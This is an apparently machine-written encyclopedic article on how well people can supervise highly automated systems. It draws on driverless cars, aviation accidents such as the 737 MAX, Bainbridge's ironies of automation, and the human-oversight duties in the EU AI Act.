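# Human capacity to oversee and operate highly automated systems

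## What people do in automated systems

*Automation* (2003), a design standard from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), defines automation as a device or system doing by itself something that a person used to do. A system is highly automated when it performs a whole task this way for long periods, whether people are watching, on call or absent. Many cars, aircraft, power grids and computer programs now fit that description. Operators are the people who run or supervise such a system and may have to intervene. Specialists in human factors, the study of how people and machines work together, have disagreed since at least the early 1980s about how well operators can do this.

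Driving shows how much a person's role can vary. The driver of an ordinary car sees the road, works out what the other cars are doing, chooses a response and carries it out. The owner of a Tesla running self-driving software sits in the driver's seat while the car changes lanes, makes turns and gets through junctions. Tesla's support page for the software, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, states that the owner must stay attentive and remains responsible for the car's speed and control at all times. A Waymo robotaxi can travel with nobody in it. When it meets a scene it cannot resolve, it sends a question to a remote worker, who answers while the car keeps driving itself.

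One wrong answer came on January 12, 2026, after an empty Waymo in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, the car sent the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan replied "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash. Five other passenger vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, so ordinary driving is not an error-free standard for judging the remote worker.

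### Supervisory control and what a machine can take over

The Tesla owner is doing what the engineer Thomas Sheridan called supervisory control, in which a person sets goals for a machine, watches it and intervenes, while the machine does the moment-to-moment control. Sheridan had in mind undersea robots, aircraft, nuclear stations and chemical plants. At a chemical plant, the machine turns the valves, while the operator plans a run, enters the settings, watches the displays, diagnoses whatever looks odd, steps in if necessary and learns something for the next run.

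Waymo's remote workers do a more limited version of this. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents who respond only when a car sends a request, without watching any vehicle continuously, and whose advice the car may use or reject. In February 2026, about 70 of them were on duty at any one time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four functions that a designer can automate separately: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A weather radar gathers information and leaves the rest to the pilot. A navigation app also analyses the information and recommends a route, but the driver still turns the wheel. In Austin, the car's cameras gathered the information, a person analysed it, and the car decided and acted. The mistake occurred in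 the analysis, the only step the car had handed to a person, and no later step caught it.

Each function can also be automated to different degrees. The "level of automation" is how much of the sensing, deciding and acting the machine does. In 1978 Sheridan and William Verplank proposed a scale of ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer doing everything. The middle levels matter most for oversight, which is watching and judging what a system does, with the power to correct or stop it. At one of these levels, the machine proposes an action and waits for approval. At a slightly higher level, it acts unless somebody objects in time. The person can veto the action at either level, but at the higher one the machine will go ahead if the person is distracted.

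Parasuraman and colleagues wanted designers to choose levels of automation by their effect on the operator, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". They proposed checking mental workload, awareness of the situation, loss of skill, and complacency, which is checking a system too little because it has been reliable. Researchers dispute whether such models predict what happens in a working control room. Replying to a fellow researcher's critique, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models built on human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. They urged their field to study the problems of real systems instead of artificial laboratory set-ups. The four functions are still useful for describing automation, but less reliable for predicting how operators will behave.

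### The SAE levels for cars

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from the engineering association SAE International, sets out the usual scale for road vehicles. It sorts driving features into six levels according to who does which part of the driving. In this table, the fallback is whoever must act when the system fails or is about to leave the conditions it can handle.

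| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: no automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Ordinary car, even with emergency braking |
| 1: driver assistance | Driver and system share | Driver | Driver | Adaptive cruise control |
| 2: partial | System | Driver | Driver | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| 3: conditional | System | System | Person, when the system asks | Feature that drives in freeway traffic jams |
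| 4: high | System | System | System, within set places and conditions | Waymo robotaxi |
| 5: full | System | System | System, wherever a typical driver could manage | Car that needs only a destination |

The step from Level 2 to Level 3 changes the person's job more than any other. At Level 2 the person must watch all the time, because the system cannot recognise some events. At Level 3 the person may stop watching but must be ready to drive again on request and must notice an obvious mechanical failure. In SAE International's example, a front tyre bursts in slow traffic, and the person should feel the car pull to one side and steer it onto the shoulder without waiting for an alert. At Level 4 the person can be asleep, because the car brings itself to a safe stop if nobody responds.

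By definition, a Level 3 system makes its request early enough for the person to respond appropriately, so Level 3 depends on an assumption about how much time people need. Only experiments and road experience can establish how many seconds that is and how it varies between people.

An automation level is also a weaker guide to the experience of driving than a buyer might expect. TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026) describes heavy use of a system that is still Level 2. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes another Level 2 system, which can cover a whole city journey. Software at this level can do nearly all the driving while the driver remains fully responsible for watching.

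The levels record the role that a design assigns to a person, regardless of what the person does. In SAE International's example, a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control is still the driver. A manufacturer can define who has to watch, but that does not establish whether the person does watch, or could keep watching for two hours on an empty motorway. Most of the disagreement about human capacity concerns these two questions.

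In *A Taxonomic Odyssey*, Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) criticise the scale on other grounds. They looked at how car users, manufacturers and policymakers use it and found that it matched neither what these groups understood nor what they needed to know. They also concluded that a clearly better scale is hard to propose.

SAE International distinguishes remote assistance, in which a distant person advises a vehicle that continues to drive itself, from remote driving, in which that person steers or brakes in real time. Public argument often blurs the two. In reply to questions from Senator Edward J. Markey, Interiano (2026) wrote in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that staff at the driverless-truck company Aurora can only advise, and that a truck which gets no answer makes a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Tesla's remote staff can drive its robotaxis at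 up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a critical report on seven companies by Markey's office. All seven declined to disclose how often their remote workers step in, so outsiders cannot tell how much human work a driverless fleet still uses. The companies also said their vehicles would disregard dangerous advice, but Markey's office cites the Austin school bus as a reason for doubt.

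### Situation awareness and the loop

A person needs to know what is going on to step in usefully. Specialists call this knowledge situation awareness. The standard definition, by the engineer Mica Endsley, has three parts: perceiving what is happening, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. A driver on a motorway sees brake lights two cars ahead, understands that traffic is backing up behind a lorry, and expects the gap in front to close within a few seconds. A driver who has just looked up from a phone may see the same brake lights just as clearly but not yet understand why they are on or foresee the gap closing.

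People usually say that a person is "in the loop" when the machine needs that person's input or decision to proceed, and "on the loop" when the machine proceeds by itself and the person can intervene. An operator is "out of the loop" after losing track of a process because the machine has been running it. This last term describes what the operator knows rather than how the system is arranged, so a person can be on the loop and out of it at the same time. An example is a Tesla driver who is supposed to be supervising the car but has spent the last ten minutes thinking about something else.

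Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, think the "human in the loop" metaphor does harm. They trace it to Sheridan's diagrams of a control loop, in which signals ran from sensors to a controller, instructions ran back to motors, and a person could join the circuit. Later writers, including Endsley, were mostly concerned with a loop of information, as when a colleague keeps someone "in the loop" by copying them into emails. Being informed in this way doesn't imply that the person is expected to act. Wilson and colleagues argue that when a company says its loan or hiring software has a human in the loop, the phrase reassures people as if the human were part of a control circuit, though that person may only be looking at a screen. They want people to ask what effect the human has and what evidence there is for it.

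In a survey of more than a hundred studies, combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Results differed by task, with losses in making decisions and gains in creating things. The presence of a person therefore does not establish whether the result is better or worse.

### Four tasks that people confuse

Much of the argument over human capacity fails to distinguish four kinds of work. Operating is controlling the process directly, as the driver of an ordinary car does. Monitoring is watching a machine control the process and noticing when something is wrong. Taking over is switching to operating from monitoring or from doing something else, usually at short notice and because conditions have become difficult. Judging is deciding whether the system should run on a given day, in given weather, in a given city, or at all.

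These tasks draw on different abilities. Operating depends on practised skill, and monitoring depends on staying attentive when nothing happens. Someone taking over has to rebuild situation awareness and then use a skill that may have weakened from lack of practice. Judging requires records, time, and the authority to say no, but not fast reflexes.

Tesla's advertising to older people shows how easily operating, monitoring and taking over can be confused. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a company video in which a 93-year-old woman uses the software to visit family and run errands. The software does most of the operating, but she still has to monitor it and take over when necessary. A personal injury lawyer told Osmonbekov that the people who would gain most from such a car are often least able to supervise it. As evidence, the article cites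 a University of Iowa study in which drivers aged 75 to 84 were more likely than those aged 45 to 64 to be at fault in crashes at traffic signals and in right turns. The drivers in that study were operating the cars themselves, so applying the result to monitoring is an inference, though a reasonable one where the weak points are eyesight and reaction time.

Tesla's safety figures have a similar gap. The company reports seven times fewer collisions in its cars with the software engaged. That figure measures the software and the owner together, so it cannot show how much the owner's supervision contributed, or what the owner would do in the rare case where the software fails badly.

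Automation removes the task of judging less than any other. Even at Level 5, SAE International leaves a driver or dispatcher to decide whether to engage the system. Regulators and manufacturers also make such judgments, on a larger scale. The US road safety agency opened an inquiry into Waymos passing school buses in October 2025, and in December Waymo notified it of a recall to update the software of 3,067 vehicles. The people involved did not have to react within seconds and could compare many incidents, but they had not ended the problem when the Austin case occurred a month after the recall notice.

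### The views and the questions between them

The dispute is about unaugmented people, meaning those whose own capacity has not been raised by drugs, brain stimulation, implants, worn devices or machine assistants. A second AI that monitors the first for the operator counts as augmentation, but training does not, and neither does a better display or a clearer alarm on the supervised system. Unaugmented people can have any level of ability, and they include both the 93-year-old in the advertisement and a test pilot.

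One view, which goes back to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is that people cannot serve as the backup to an automated system because automation takes away the practice and involvement a backup needs. Others hold that people keep up well enough when designers build the system around what people can do, and they attribute the famous failures to poor design. Some think unaided people will fall behind whatever the design, and look to augmentation to close the gap. Builders of Level 4 vehicles hold, in effect, that the machine should be its own fallback and that people should advise it and decide where it runs.

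Anyone choosing between these views needs answers to some factual questions:

1. Can people keep watching a system that rarely fails, without growing complacent or following its wrong advice?
2. Can they take back control in time?
3. Do their skills last when machines do the work?
4. How much do training and required practice restore?
5. How many machines can one person supervise, a number that researchers call fan-out?
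6. What can people check when a system acts too fast, or in too much detail, to follow?
7. Can augmentation make up the difference?
8. Where machines need fewer operators, do the displaced workers find other paid work?
9. What happens to people who cannot take part in an automated economy, as workers or as users of its services?

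## The case that people cannot serve as the backup

The classic statement of this view is Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about process plants and flight decks. It argues that the more advanced an automatic system is, the more may depend on its operator, and that automation also leaves the operator less able to help. This ran against prevailing opinion. According to Strauch's 2017 tribute, also titled *Ironies of Automation*, the finding of operator error in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear station had led managers, designers and regulators to call for systems without operators.

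Experiments on operators can support or refute Bainbridge's premises about people, but not her premises that follow from the reasons for automating.

### The premises

An engineer who regards operators as unreliable will automate as much as possible and leave them the tasks the engineer could not think how to automate. These tasks tend to be hard and may have nothing else in common. This premise is mostly logical, because if a machine cannot do everything, somebody has to do the rest. Waymo's question about the school bus in Austin was one of these leftover tasks. Bainbridge also complains that designers may give little thought to supporting operators in these tasks. That claim is empirical, and a good designer could prove it wrong.

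In a process plant, the tasks left to people are watching the automatic controls and taking over when they fail. Bainbridge cited Norman Mackworth's vigilance experiments and held that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. If an alarm is added, somebody still has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it, so that nothing looks wrong until the fault is beyond control.

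People take over from automation when something has already gone wrong and the job needs more skill than usual. An experienced process operator can move the output smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while a novice overshoots and the output swings back and forth around the target. Physical skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may perform like a novice. Such an operator will also struggle to tell whether an odd reading means a fault in the plant or a misjudged action a moment earlier.

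Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the early 1980s relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never acquire those skills. Which skills fade, and how fast, are empirical questions.

Even a skilled operator has to know what the process is doing when they take over. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to rescue an automated process in a hurry doesn't have that time and must act on very little information. It is hard to dispute that people need some time, but how much depends on the task. A car on a motorway is easier to understand than a chemical plant.

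The last premise is that people cannot adequately check a computer's decisions, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task" for the human monitor. Where engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, using more factors and more exact criteria, so a person cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules. If the plant uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough, the person also has no sound basis for rejecting its answer.

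This is a logical point, but it applies only to checking by redoing the computer's work. Bainbridge acknowledged that an operator could still judge whether a decision was acceptable, and judging a result can be much easier than producing it. A Tesla driver cannot recompute the car's path but can see that it leads into a barrier. How well this works depends on how fast the system acts and how obvious its errors are.

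Bainbridge also thought the job was bad for people because it was very boring and carried a lot of responsibility, but gave them no opportunity to gain or keep the abilities it demanded. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where the operators went back to manual control at night unless managers stayed to stop them.

### When not to build the plant

Much of Bainbridge's paper proposes remedies, most of which have drawbacks, and it does not conclude that automation was a mistake. Alarms, even alarms on alarms, can direct operators to a rare event, but too many flashing red lights will confuse them. Automatic systems should fail obviously rather than degrade gradually. If a person has to follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should use methods and a pace that the person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient.

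Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift to preserve their skill. If a plant's managers rejected that idea, they would have to pay for simulators. A primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process, but operators need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has foreseen, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Bainbridge thought it ironic to train operators to follow written procedures and then expect them to supply the intelligence that the procedures lack. Operators get the least practice on the most reliable systems, so those systems may need the most spending on training.

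For emergencies, the right remedy depends on how fast things go wrong and whether the process can simply stop.

| Situation | Bainbridge's remedy |
|---|---|
| Stopping is simple and cheap | The system shuts itself down |
| The process can wait several minutes | An operator works out what is happening and responds |
| Failure is faster, but leaves time for a practised response | An operator responds from frequent simulator practice, and the machine takes any steps the person has no time for |
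| Failure takes a few seconds, without warning | A reliable automatic response, whatever it costs |

If engineers cannot provide that automatic response, and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, Bainbridge says nobody should build the plant. By this reasoning, a system has no backup if it depends on a person to save it within seconds.

The table also shows why the same premises can lead to different designs. Something or somebody has to stabilise an aircraft in flight, Bainbridge's own example, because it cannot just stop the way a car on a city street usually can.

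### Removing the driver

Waymo began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, and its engineers at first planned to keep a driver as the backup. Waymo's *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes how they changed their minds. In the fall of 2012, Google employees from outside the project volunteered to use its Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They drove to the freeway, merged, settled into one lane and switched on the software. The engineers told them to pay attention all the time and be ready to take over at any moment. The volunteers signed forms promising to do so and knew they were on camera.

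The test users found their commutes less tiring, and one woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner afterwards. But they did not keep watching the road. One man, travelling at 65 miles per hour, turned round to search the back seat for his laptop so that he could charge his phone. *Google ditched autopilot driving feature after test user napped behind wheel* (Dave, 2017) reported that videos from the tests, which Waymo dated to 2013, also showed people sleeping and putting on makeup. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said that a couple of days after the napping incident, the company dropped the idea of handing control back to a driver. "It's hard to take over because they have lost contextual awareness," he said.

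This was a weak experiment. Waymo's account has no comparison group and no count of how many people misbehaved, and the company has since had a commercial reason to tell the story. Waymo also wanted to offer rides to people who cannot drive, which gave it another motive for the decision. Still, these volunteers had promised to watch and knew that a camera was recording them, so ordinary owners might well do worse.

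The crash record since then is good. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. By its own analysis, they were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. The rate of injury-causing crashes was 0.67 per million miles, against an estimated 3.77 for human drivers. Waymo's researchers estimate the human figures from police reports, giving more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most and correcting the injury figure for the roughly one-third of injury crashes that people never report.

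An outside check came close to the same result for injuries. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US car insurers, analyzed companies' crash reports, excluding incidents too minor for an ordinary driver to report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer police-reportable crashes of all kinds than human drivers, over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The advantage was 76% in Phoenix but 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than that of human drivers. The full study, *Rise of the machines*, also found that the cars were 91% less likely per mile to rear-end another vehicle.

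These comparisons show that a car with nobody at the wheel can be safer than the average driver on those streets, but they don't measure what an attentive person in the driver's seat would have added. Measuring that would require comparing Waymo's cars with the same cars carrying a backup driver.

The human benchmark in Waymo's analysis also leaves out freeways, which California barred the company's cars from using in November 2026. On November 5, three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 (Associated Press, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic on Highway 280. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles imposed the ban from November 11, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" despite earlier corrective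 measures (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026).

Waymo replied that the incidents near the Route 101 site involved no collisions or injuries, but it suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them. That was five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). Safety problems had now halted its freeway rides in California twice in 2026, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter). Later that month, Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) that one of the two recalls had no fix yet.

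Sataua (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, reports both the ban and the crash record, which are compatible. A car that drives into a work zone without hitting anyone does not add to the crash rate, but it gives the road crew good reason to worry. Roadworks are also irregular situations, which designers find hard to automate, as Bainbridge's first premise would suggest. An alert driver would probably have noticed the closure and steered away, but Google's tests give reason to doubt that a backup driver would have been alert.

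Waymo still has remote staff who respond to requests for guidance from its cars, and officials decide where the cars may run. The officials' job is closer to what Bainbridge thought people did well, which was solving problems without time pressure.

### Oversight as a false safeguard

Lawmakers have often required a person to oversee software that helps decide who gets a loan, a job or a welfare payment. The legal scholar Ben Green thinks this is a mistake. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 such policies and found that people cannot do what the policies ask of them, which includes spotting an algorithm's errors and correcting its biases. He also found that the promise of human oversight therefore makes faulty algorithms look acceptable, so agencies adopt tools they should have rejected, and both agencies and vendors can avoid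 responsibility for the harm.

Green would put the burden on institutions instead. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then review the case and approve or reject it. This resembles Bainbridge's rule about plants, since a system that is acceptable only with a working backup should not go ahead without one.

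*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy regulator for EU institutions, includes several cases that fit Green's description. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got. Advisers could overrule the algorithm, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance, and some managers discouraged or prohibited overruling it. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were supposed to review automated demands to repay welfare benefits, but performance targets rewarded them for volume.

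In an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions, some of them with recommendations from an AI system. Those who received recommendations were no more likely to follow fair ones than unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests first. The obstacles in Poland and Australia were mainly organisational, so they are evidence against those arrangements more than against human ability. The experiment is stronger evidence against human ability, though its participants also deferred to their employers.

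An overseer who cannot prevent a failure can still be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator similarly absorbs moral and legal responsibility, which protects the technology and the company behind it, even if the operator had little control over what happened. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to fly by hand.

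The 2018 death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, is a more awkward case. An Uber test car struck the woman while its safety driver was watching a television show on a phone. US accident investigators found that the distraction had kept the driver from acting in time, but also that Uber had not done enough to make sure its driver was watching the road. Prosecutors charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment, and brought no charges against Uber. The driver was plainly at fault, but Google had seen its own employees behave in much the same way years earlier, so a company designing such a job in 2018 could have expected this behavior.

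### The legal duties and the regulators' reply

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as software for hiring or credit scoring. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or miss what it fails to flag. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

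Neither duty applies yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply to some of these systems from December 2, 2027, and to the others from August 2, 2028.

On paper, Article 26 answers the failures in Poland, where advisers lacked training and, in practice, authority. It does less to address Bainbridge's premise that skill fades. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion piece from July 2026, argues that a law can guarantee that someone is able to intervene, but not that this person can still tell when to do so. Its example is a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by an AI and gradually becomes less able to notice what is missing from them. The lawyer is hypothetical, and the effect on such reviewers is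 so far a prediction.

European regulators accept much of the criticism. The European Data Protection Supervisor warns against treating the overseer as a scapegoat and against using human review to excuse a defective system. It still holds that oversight can work under four conditions, which it takes from Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, real freedom to overrule it, and intentions that fit the role.

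The EDPS also suggests that employers allow enough time for each review and show trainees examples of the system going wrong. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the system's output, or a second person could review important decisions. Most of these measures suit a welfare office better than a moving car, because they only work if the decision can wait.

Green and the regulators still differ on timing. Green wants evidence, before an agency adopts the system, that the overseers can do the job. Articles 14 and 26 require suitable conditions and suitable people, but neither specifies how many of the system's errors those people must catch.

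Security screening has one way to get such a figure. Software called Threat Image Projection inserts fictional dangerous items into X-ray images at unpredictable moments, then shows screeners whether they caught each one. It gives the employer a record of how often each screener misses an item. Bainbridge had warned against keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it. Threat Image Projection avoids this problem because it fakes the contents of the bag while the machine keeps working normally. A bank or welfare office could plant false cases in the same way, but only where its staff agree on the right answer.

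## The case that people keep up when systems are designed for them

Bainbridge treated design as a way to limit the harm that automation does to operators. Advocates of human-centred automation expect more from design. They think people can supervise highly automated systems well, and that many failures blamed on human limits began with a machine that did not show what it was doing or took over decisions the operator needed to make.

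### What human-centred designers want

The physician Charles Billings, who worked on aviation safety at NASA, made the classic case for this view in *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991). He argued that pilots must be in command because they are responsible for the flight. To be in command, they have to be involved and informed, which requires automation they can monitor and predict. Billings also wanted the automation to monitor the pilots.

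In *Human-centred automation for ATM*, Dekker recalls that Billings applied the same reasoning to air traffic controllers and thought it made no sense to hold them responsible for something over which they lacked full authority. Companies that hold people responsible in this way create what Elish calls moral crumple zones.

In a later book, Billings traced the main problems of cockpit automation to its complexity, coupling, autonomy and opacity. Coupling means that a change in one part of the system affects other parts, sometimes in ways that are hard to foresee.

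Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how these problems affected airline crews. Pilots told them that flight computers sometimes surprised them, for example by changing mode without a command. Sarter and Woods concluded that such a powerful machine has to be a "team player" that makes its intentions visible, warns people before it reaches its limits and is easy to redirect. If ice builds up on one wing, for example, an autopilot may hold the aircraft level until it can correct no further, then hand over an aircraft that is about to roll. A human co-pilot would have mentioned the growing pull on the controls. However, *Safety and Automation in Aviation*, a set of briefing slides, advises caution about calling automation another crewmember, because people may then form false expectations of its behaviour.

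Endsley's approach to designing for situation awareness starts from what the operator is trying to achieve. A fuel gauge shows a pilot how much fuel is left, but the pilot has to work out whether that is enough to reach another airport if the first one closes. A display that directly shows whether there is enough fuel supports understanding and foresight, the second and third parts of Endsley's definition of situation awareness.

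The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the assumption in Sheridan's ten levels that a person loses whatever control the machine gains. He treats automation and human control as separate scales, and thinks a good design can score high on both. A phone camera sets the focus and exposure automatically, while the user frames the picture, sees a preview and decides when to shoot. The example is persuasive for tasks where a person can inspect the result and try again. A driver has much less opportunity to do either when a car changes lanes at motorway speed.

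### Crews that prevented accidents

Accident statistics leave out much of what operators contribute, because a fault that a crew handles well seldom leads to an investigation. A joint working group of regulators and industry tried to correct for this in the FAA's *OUFPMS Report* (2013). According to the business-aviation association NBAA (2014), the group used worldwide data from normal operations as well as accidents and incidents, and interviewed manufacturers, airlines and training organisations.

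The group found that pilots regularly reduce risks and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. On about one in five normal flights, the crew had to manage an aircraft malfunction. Many malfunctions are minor, so this figure shows how often designers depend on crews, but not how many accidents the crews prevented. The group also found that pilots sometimes rely too much on automation and hesitate to intervene.

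The crew of Qantas Flight 32 saved a damaged aircraft. On November 4, 2010, an engine on their Airbus A380 blew apart shortly after take-off from Singapore, with 469 people aboard. Fragments damaged the wing, wiring, and fuel and hydraulic systems. The aircraft's computers produced dozens of fault messages with procedures attached, and the crew spent about 50 minutes working through them. They decided against transferring fuel as the messages suggested, because they could not tell whether the fuel system was intact. A program for calculating landing distance gave no result until they changed some of its inputs. It then calculated that they could stop with 100 metres of runway to spare. They landed, and nobody was hurt.

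The crew had advantages that many operators lack. Five pilots were in the cockpit, two of them to carry out checks, and the aircraft stayed controllable long enough for them to think. In Bainbridge's terms, the response could wait several minutes, and the crew did what she thought people could do in that time.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two Boeing 737 MAX crashes are the best-known accidents involving automation that the operators had not heard of. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which could push the nose down by moving the horizontal part of the tail. It acted without a command from the pilots and relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If that sensor read too high,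 MCAS could push the nose down in normal flight. Pilots could reverse the movement with a switch, but MCAS would start again five seconds later.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It expected a malfunction to look like a runaway tail motor, a familiar fault for which pilots already had a checklist.

On October 29, 2018, an angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high, and the automated system MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, who did not counter it strongly enough. All 189 people aboard died. The evening before, a different crew, with an extra pilot in the cockpit, had faced the same fault in the same aircraft. They cut power to the motor that moves the horizontal stabilizer and completed the flight.

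After the crash, Boeing and the FAA reminded airlines of the checklist. On March 10, 2019, the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did cut the power, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that the force of the air kept them from turning the tail's hand wheel. They had left the engines at take-off thrust, which added to the speed. When they restored power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people aboard.

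US accident investigators found that Boeing had assumed pilots would recognise the problem and respond correctly within seconds. Its simulator tests had reproduced the movement of the tail but not the warnings that a faulty sensor also sets off, such as a shaking control column and disagreeing airspeed displays. Real crews had to find the right checklist while dealing with these warnings.

The Lion Air crash strongly supports the human-centred view, because Boeing withheld information that the pilots responsible for the aircraft needed. The Ethiopian crash shows that information alone was not enough. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors, act only once each time it detected a high angle of attack, and never move the tail further than pilots could counter with the control column. Regulators also required simulator training. Most of the changes therefore made it less likely that pilots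 would need to step in.

Mumaw (2024), in *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures*, argues that human factors specialists should focus on how an interface shows the crew what the automation is doing. Skraaning and Jamieson, who study nuclear control rooms, think this is too narrow. They want researchers to identify recurring ways automation fails before choosing remedies. The MAX case supports them, because even a perfect display would have left MCAS with too much power and only one sensor.

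### Keeping people partly involved

Many human-centred designers advise against automating a whole task if a person may have to take over. An experiment in *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) supports this advice. When the computer found and identified targets but left the firing decision to the pilots, they responded faster in a monitoring task than under full automation.

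The wider evidence is less encouraging. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend a 2014 meta-analysis by several of them. It combined 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. The degree is higher if a machine does more of a step, or if it also takes over later steps such as deciding and acting. The analysts ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how strongly it correlated with each outcome, on a scale from −1 to +1.

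| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance when a person takes over after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as operators rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

Wickens calls this pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. It counts against the idea that a middle level of automation can give the benefits without the drawbacks. But recovery suffered much more when machines went from analysing information to choosing an action, with a correlation of −0.90. That figure is shaky, because at least half of the six experiments behind the comparison did not measure recovery. If the pattern is real, designers who worry about recovery should leave at least part of the choice to the person, because making choices helps people keep track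 of the situation.

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that this applied to experts. Only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, and those four found no significant harm to recovery or awareness where they measured it. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) reports their own test in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room. Eight crews of licensed operators used software that automated their written procedures to varying degrees. One valve stuck open while the crews spent about half an hour testing the plant's pressure relief system. A later disturbance, followed by an automatic reactor shutdown, made the stuck valve dangerous, and the crews had to close another valve quickly to prevent a loss of coolant. More automation improved the crews' situation awareness and had no measurable effect on their workload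 or how well they coped.

Wickens and colleagues replied that a valve had failed while the software kept working, so the experiment had not tested a failure of the automation. They also criticised the measure of awareness, which asked operators how important various readings had been rather than what the readings were. The operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems with more automation, and eight crews might have been too few to reveal a difference in performance.

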